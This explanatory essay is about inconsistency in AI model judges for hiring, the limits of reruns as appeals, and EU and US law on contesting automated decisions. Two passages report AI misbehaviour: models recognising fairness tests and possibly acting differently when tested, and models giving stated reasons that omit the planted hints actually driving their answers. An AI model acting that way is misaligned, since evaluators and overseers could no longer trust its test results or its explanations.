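Noise may affect some groups more than others, contrary to an assumption behind the like-cases argument, and the usual comparison of success rates could miss the difference. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, half of whom deserve scores 3 points above the pass mark and half 3 points below it. If call noise has a standard deviation of 3 points for the first group and 6 for the second, about 50 people pass in each group, but the judge makes about 16 wrong decisions in the first group and 31 in the second. The extra noise helps the second group's weaker applicants and hurts its stronger ones.

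The same amount of noise can also harm one group more than another. If one group's members tend to be closer to the pass mark, perhaps because they had worse schools, more of their results will depend on the particular model call.

There is little evidence on whether noise itself differs between groups. Priest's study comes closest to testing this. One of its judges was the decision model Jev, and the uncertainty in Jev's probabilities varied little with the writer's apparent age, education or class. Priest also checked whether having people review the 20% of cases where Jev was least certain would affect some groups more than others, and detected no difference. That doesn't rule out a small difference, and a language model imitated the writing styles, so it may have missed features of how real people write.

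Ul Haq and colleagues show how noise can hide bias. Rerunning the judge on unchanged CVs replaced about 18% of the shortlist for GPT-6.1 Sol and 30% for GPT-6 Luna. Adding a name or a line about gender, ethnicity or origin removed between 4% and 15% of shortlisted candidates for Sol and between 25% and 50% for Luna. Someone who compared two CVs in a single run could easily mistake noise for discrimination, or the reverse. Neither model showed a statistically significant difference in average scores between groups, but Luna's noise was large enough to conceal a small difference. The repeated runs used CVs without names, so we can't tell from them whether the noise was greater for some groups.

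A judge may also seem unbiased because it can hardly tell candidates apart. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) makes this point about one of the CV screeners it tested, although ten of the paper's thirteen model variants had good or excellent repeatability.

Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable gap between Black and white applicants in the hiring decisions of any model they tested. But when they asked Claude Sonnet 5 to classify the requests, it identified all of the undisguised ones as fairness tests, along with 48% of the disguised ones and 10% of those that showed a single candidate.

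The clearest group difference in these studies comes from agreement between judges, not from noise. In Bone and colleagues' experiment, 20.1% of the older candidates were usually rejected by at least nine of the ten post-trained models, compared with 14.5% of the younger ones, though the two groups' CVs differed only in name and graduation date. An employer could test for unequal noise by running similarly matched CVs many times each and comparing how often the verdict changes for each group.

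## What an appeal can achieve against an inconsistent judge

The applicant with 58 points will probably want their own case reviewed, whether or not the process is fair overall. A decision is contestable if the person it affects can find out how it was made, argue that it was wrong and get it changed. This requires a record of the input and the model version, the reasons that produced the outcome, a standard to argue from, and a reviewer who can change the result. A judge that gives different verdicts on identical input makes each of these harder to provide.

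If a judge always gives the same output for the same input, the company can recover a lost verdict by running the CV through it again. If the judge is inconsistent, the log of the original call is the only evidence of what happened. The log has to include the settings, the order of the entries and the full reply, along with any other calls whose results the company ignored.

A standard is useful to an applicant only if meeting it makes a difference. An applicant rejected for lacking a certificate can send it in, but one who scored 58 when another call to the model could have returned 62 has no mistake to point to. Comparing their CV with a successful one may not help either, because the successful one might have failed on another call.

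The reviewer may have the least information. A recruiter who sees only the score of 58 and a paragraph of criticism will find it easy to agree with both. Even a careful reviewer may be unable to change the result if the company has already filled the job.

### Why a rerun is not an appeal

The cheapest response to a complaint is to run the model again. If an entry has a chance $p$ of passing on each call and the calls are independent, its chance of passing at least once in $n$ tries is

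$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

When an appeal consists of three fresh tries, the company's rule for counting passes affects the outcome more than anything the applicant could say. An entry with a 30% chance of passing each try will pass at least once 66% of the time, whatever its merit. If the company requires two passes out of three, the chance falls to 22%, and if it requires all three, it falls to 3%.

Reruns also only turn fails into passes, because people who passed do not ask for another try. Suppose 100 applicants deserve an interview and each passes 80% of the time, while another 100 do not deserve one and each passes 30% of the time. The first run passes 80 of the deserving and 30 of the others. If everyone who failed then gets three more tries and needs only one pass, the totals rise to about 100 and 76. The reruns add 20 people who deserve an interview and 46 who do not, so the deserving share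 of those who pass falls from 73% to 57%.

If the judge has no call noise, a rerun repeats the original verdict, including any bias behind it. With or without noise, no one considers an argument from the applicant in a rerun, as they would in an appeal.

Reruns are still useful as evidence. If a rejected CV passes on 45 of 100 calls, the applicant can show that the rejection depended heavily on chance. Somebody then has to decide whether the CV is good enough, because the pass rate does not establish that.

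### Whether written reasons explain the verdict

Good reasons for a verdict do not show that a model judge would reach the same verdict if asked again. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal cases, the models supported opposite verdicts with equally sound analysis. A model judge can still give a page of reasons with every verdict, which is more than most rejected applicants get from a human recruiter.

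In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether the reasons a model gives reveal what influenced its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and asked for step-by-step reasoning. In some versions they added an irrelevant influence, either by making "A" the right answer in every worked example or by including a remark that the user favoured a particular answer. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points, and the models' explanations almost never mentioned the influence.

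One question was whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without the planted influence, the model explained that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football, and called the sentence plausible. With the influence, the model explained that "eighteen" probably referred to a yard line in another sport, and called the sentence implausible. Someone who knew little about football might have accepted either explanation.

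Those models are now very old. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a planted hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. These models are also no longer current, and in both experiments the researchers deliberately chose improper influences. The results show that stated reasons can leave out a cause of the verdict, but they don't show that this usually happens.

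A model's stated reasons can affect its verdict only if they are written before it. Even then, they may not explain why an applicant failed on one call to the model and would have passed on the next. If a random draw early in the reply set the direction of the reasoning, that draw is part of the explanation, and the model has no way to detect it.

A company can check how well a stated reason explains a rejection by repeating the call. Suppose a CV fails on 60 calls out of 100, and 54 of those 60 replies criticise the missing certificate. If 36 of the 40 passing replies include the same criticism, it appears in 90% of both groups and does not distinguish rejections from passes. Adding the certificate and repeating the calls would show more directly whether it matters.

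### European law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Running the model again would not meet the demand for human intervention.

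In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an employer to avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter approve every rejection. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and the agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. An applicant's score may therefore fall under Article 22 if the recruiter turns down nearly everyone below 60, though the court did not say how heavily a company must rely on the score.

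*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with what a person can find out about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

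The court suggested that a company could explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. This works well for a fixed formula but can mislead when the judge is noisy. Suppose a CV passes on 42% of calls, and on 58% with a certificate added. A company that tries the improved CV once and sees it pass might tell the applicant that the certificate would have made the difference. Yet the unchanged CV would also have had a 42% chance of passing on a second call. An accurate explanation would have to give both percentages.

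The EU may soon relax Article 22. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. An early compromise in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, seemed to drop the rewrite, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. But a change was back by June. The draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) keeps the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, but clarifies that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would make automated screening easier for employers to justify. Under the draft, companies should also choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated systems, which may not be the most consistent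 one.

The governments agreed on their position in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament come next. The existing Article 22 applies until the negotiations produce a law.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires systems the Act classifies as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, education and credit, to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. A judge could arguably meet this requirement while giving individuals erratic verdicts. If it judges 80% of applicants correctly every month, its accuracy is consistent, even if a rerun would change which 20% it gets wrong.

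Article 86 lets a person adversely affected by a decision ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, it also covers decisions a human makes based on the system's output. It does not give the person a right to a new decision.

Neither provision helps applicants much yet. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and exams, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, so probably no one can rely on it until the rules defining that category apply.

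### Public bodies in the United States

The European rules above cover both public bodies and private companies. American law distinguishes between them more sharply, because the constitutional right to due process restrains only government, and the federal ban on arbitrary administrative action covers only federal agencies.

The Supreme Court applied that ban in *Judulang v. Holder* (2011). Some long-term residents facing deportation could ask for permission to stay, but the immigration appeals board let them ask only if the legal ground for deporting them closely matched a ground for refusing people entry. The match had nothing to do with how serious the person's offence was or whether they deserved to stay, and it could depend on which charge an official happened to choose. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous court, compared the policy to flipping a coin and held that it was arbitrary.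 The government had argued that the policy saved money, but Kagan replied that saving money could not justify an arbitrary policy.

Unlike a noisy judge, the board's rule gave the same answer every time it was applied to the same charge, much like a contest that passes essays according to a hash function. *Judulang* therefore supports the argument that a federal agency using a model judge cannot let random variation between calls decide who gets a hearing, and that setting the temperature to zero is not enough to answer the complaint.

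In the Houston teachers' case (2017), the school district used private software to estimate from pupils' test results how much each teacher had contributed, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. The software company kept its method secret, so teachers could not verify their scores. Correcting one score could also change other teachers' scores, and the district did not offer to recalculate. A federal judge ruled that the teachers' claim of unfair procedure could go to trial. He did not require the company to reveal its trade secrets, reasoning that the proper remedy would be to stop the district from using secret scores for dismissal decisions.

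The district settled the case before a final verdict and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently check. The judge had rejected the teachers' separate argument that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for decisions. On this reasoning, a public employer has more freedom to use an imperfect measure than an uncheckable one. A noisy model judge could fail for being uncheckable if nobody had kept a record of the original call, since a teacher could not reproduce the score even with full access to the model.

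A due process claim also requires that the government take something the person already has a right to, such as a job under contract. Applicants for a city job usually have no such right, so their claim is weaker than the Houston teachers'.

### Private employers and *Mobley v. Workday*

A private American employer generally does not have to give rejected applicants reasons or an appeal. For most applicants, the main legal route for challenging a rejection is discrimination law. Lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, and the organiser of a paid contest must follow its own published rules.

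*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers that used its platform rejected him more than 100 times, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only qualifications. Mobley argues that Workday acted as the employers' agent, not that it was the employer (Law and the Workplace, 2025, *AI bias lawsuit against Workday reaches next stage*). In July 2024 the court allowed that claim to proceed.

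In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally let other applicants over 40 join the age claim against Workday. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she reasoned that they could use common evidence to establish whether Workday's system put older applicants at a disadvantage, even though employers gave its recommendations different weight. HR Dive reports that in March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants.

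Lin's June 2026 ruling allowed additional claims under California law to go forward but did not decide whether Workday was liable. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday can be directly liable for its own part in screening, even if its customers are not. They add that applicants outside California can rely on the state's law because Workday allegedly ran the tools from there.

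On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to certify wider classes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored, sorted or screened most of these people. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak without the rate of each outcome. If a feature cut an applicant's chance of an interview from 5% to 2%, almost all applicants to either group of employers would still report rejection or silence. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

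The dispute over who was scored shows how much an appeal depends on records the applicant does not hold. The case will not establish a right to consistent scoring, because its claims concern the treatment of protected groups. If a model judge rejected people of every age and race equally erratically, these laws would probably not protect them.

Newer state and city rules have the same focus. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. New York City requires annual bias audits of some automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Because a bias audit compares selection rates between groups, a tool that selected candidates at random would probably pass.

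### What each remedy repairs

An organisation that wants its decisions to be contestable has to do more than most of these laws require. Four common remedies address different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model version and full logs | The record of what happened | A bad verdict, now well documented |
| Published variation tests | Knowledge of how often verdicts change | The verdict on any one entry |
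| Several votes with the order swapped | Much of the call noise and the advantage of position | Stable preferences unrelated to merit |
| Human review of close calls | Many errors near the cut-off | Errors far from the cut-off, and the reviewer's own |

Logs should come first because the other remedies are hard to check without them. Logs are also cheap to keep, although keeping them longer means holding applicants' personal data for longer. Fixing the model version helps only while the provider still runs it, so the organisation should save the outputs of any variation tests as well as the instructions for repeating them.

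A published test could report how often verdicts change when the company repeats calls, swaps the order or rewords the instruction, with separate figures for entries near the cut-off. An overall flip rate of 3% may reassure most applicants but be irrelevant to someone whose own result changes on 40% of calls, so applicants also need the results of any repeated calls on their own entries. If the company took 11 votes, a rejection by 6 to 5 gives the applicant a much better reason to appeal than one by 11 to 0.

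Repeated votes and reviews of close calls will not catch a steady bias that puts a good CV far below the pass mark. The company therefore needs to let candidates appeal even when their scores were not close, and to check a random sample of clear rejections. It should also sample clear passes, because candidates who passed wrongly have no reason to appeal.

The review has to be a fresh judgment. The reviewer should read the CV and the applicant's argument before seeing the model's score, apply the published criteria and write down a decision. The company also has to be able to act on that decision, for example by keeping a few interview slots open until the appeals are over. In a contest with one prize, the organiser can review the finalists before announcing a winner, because correcting the result later would mean taking the prize away from someone else.
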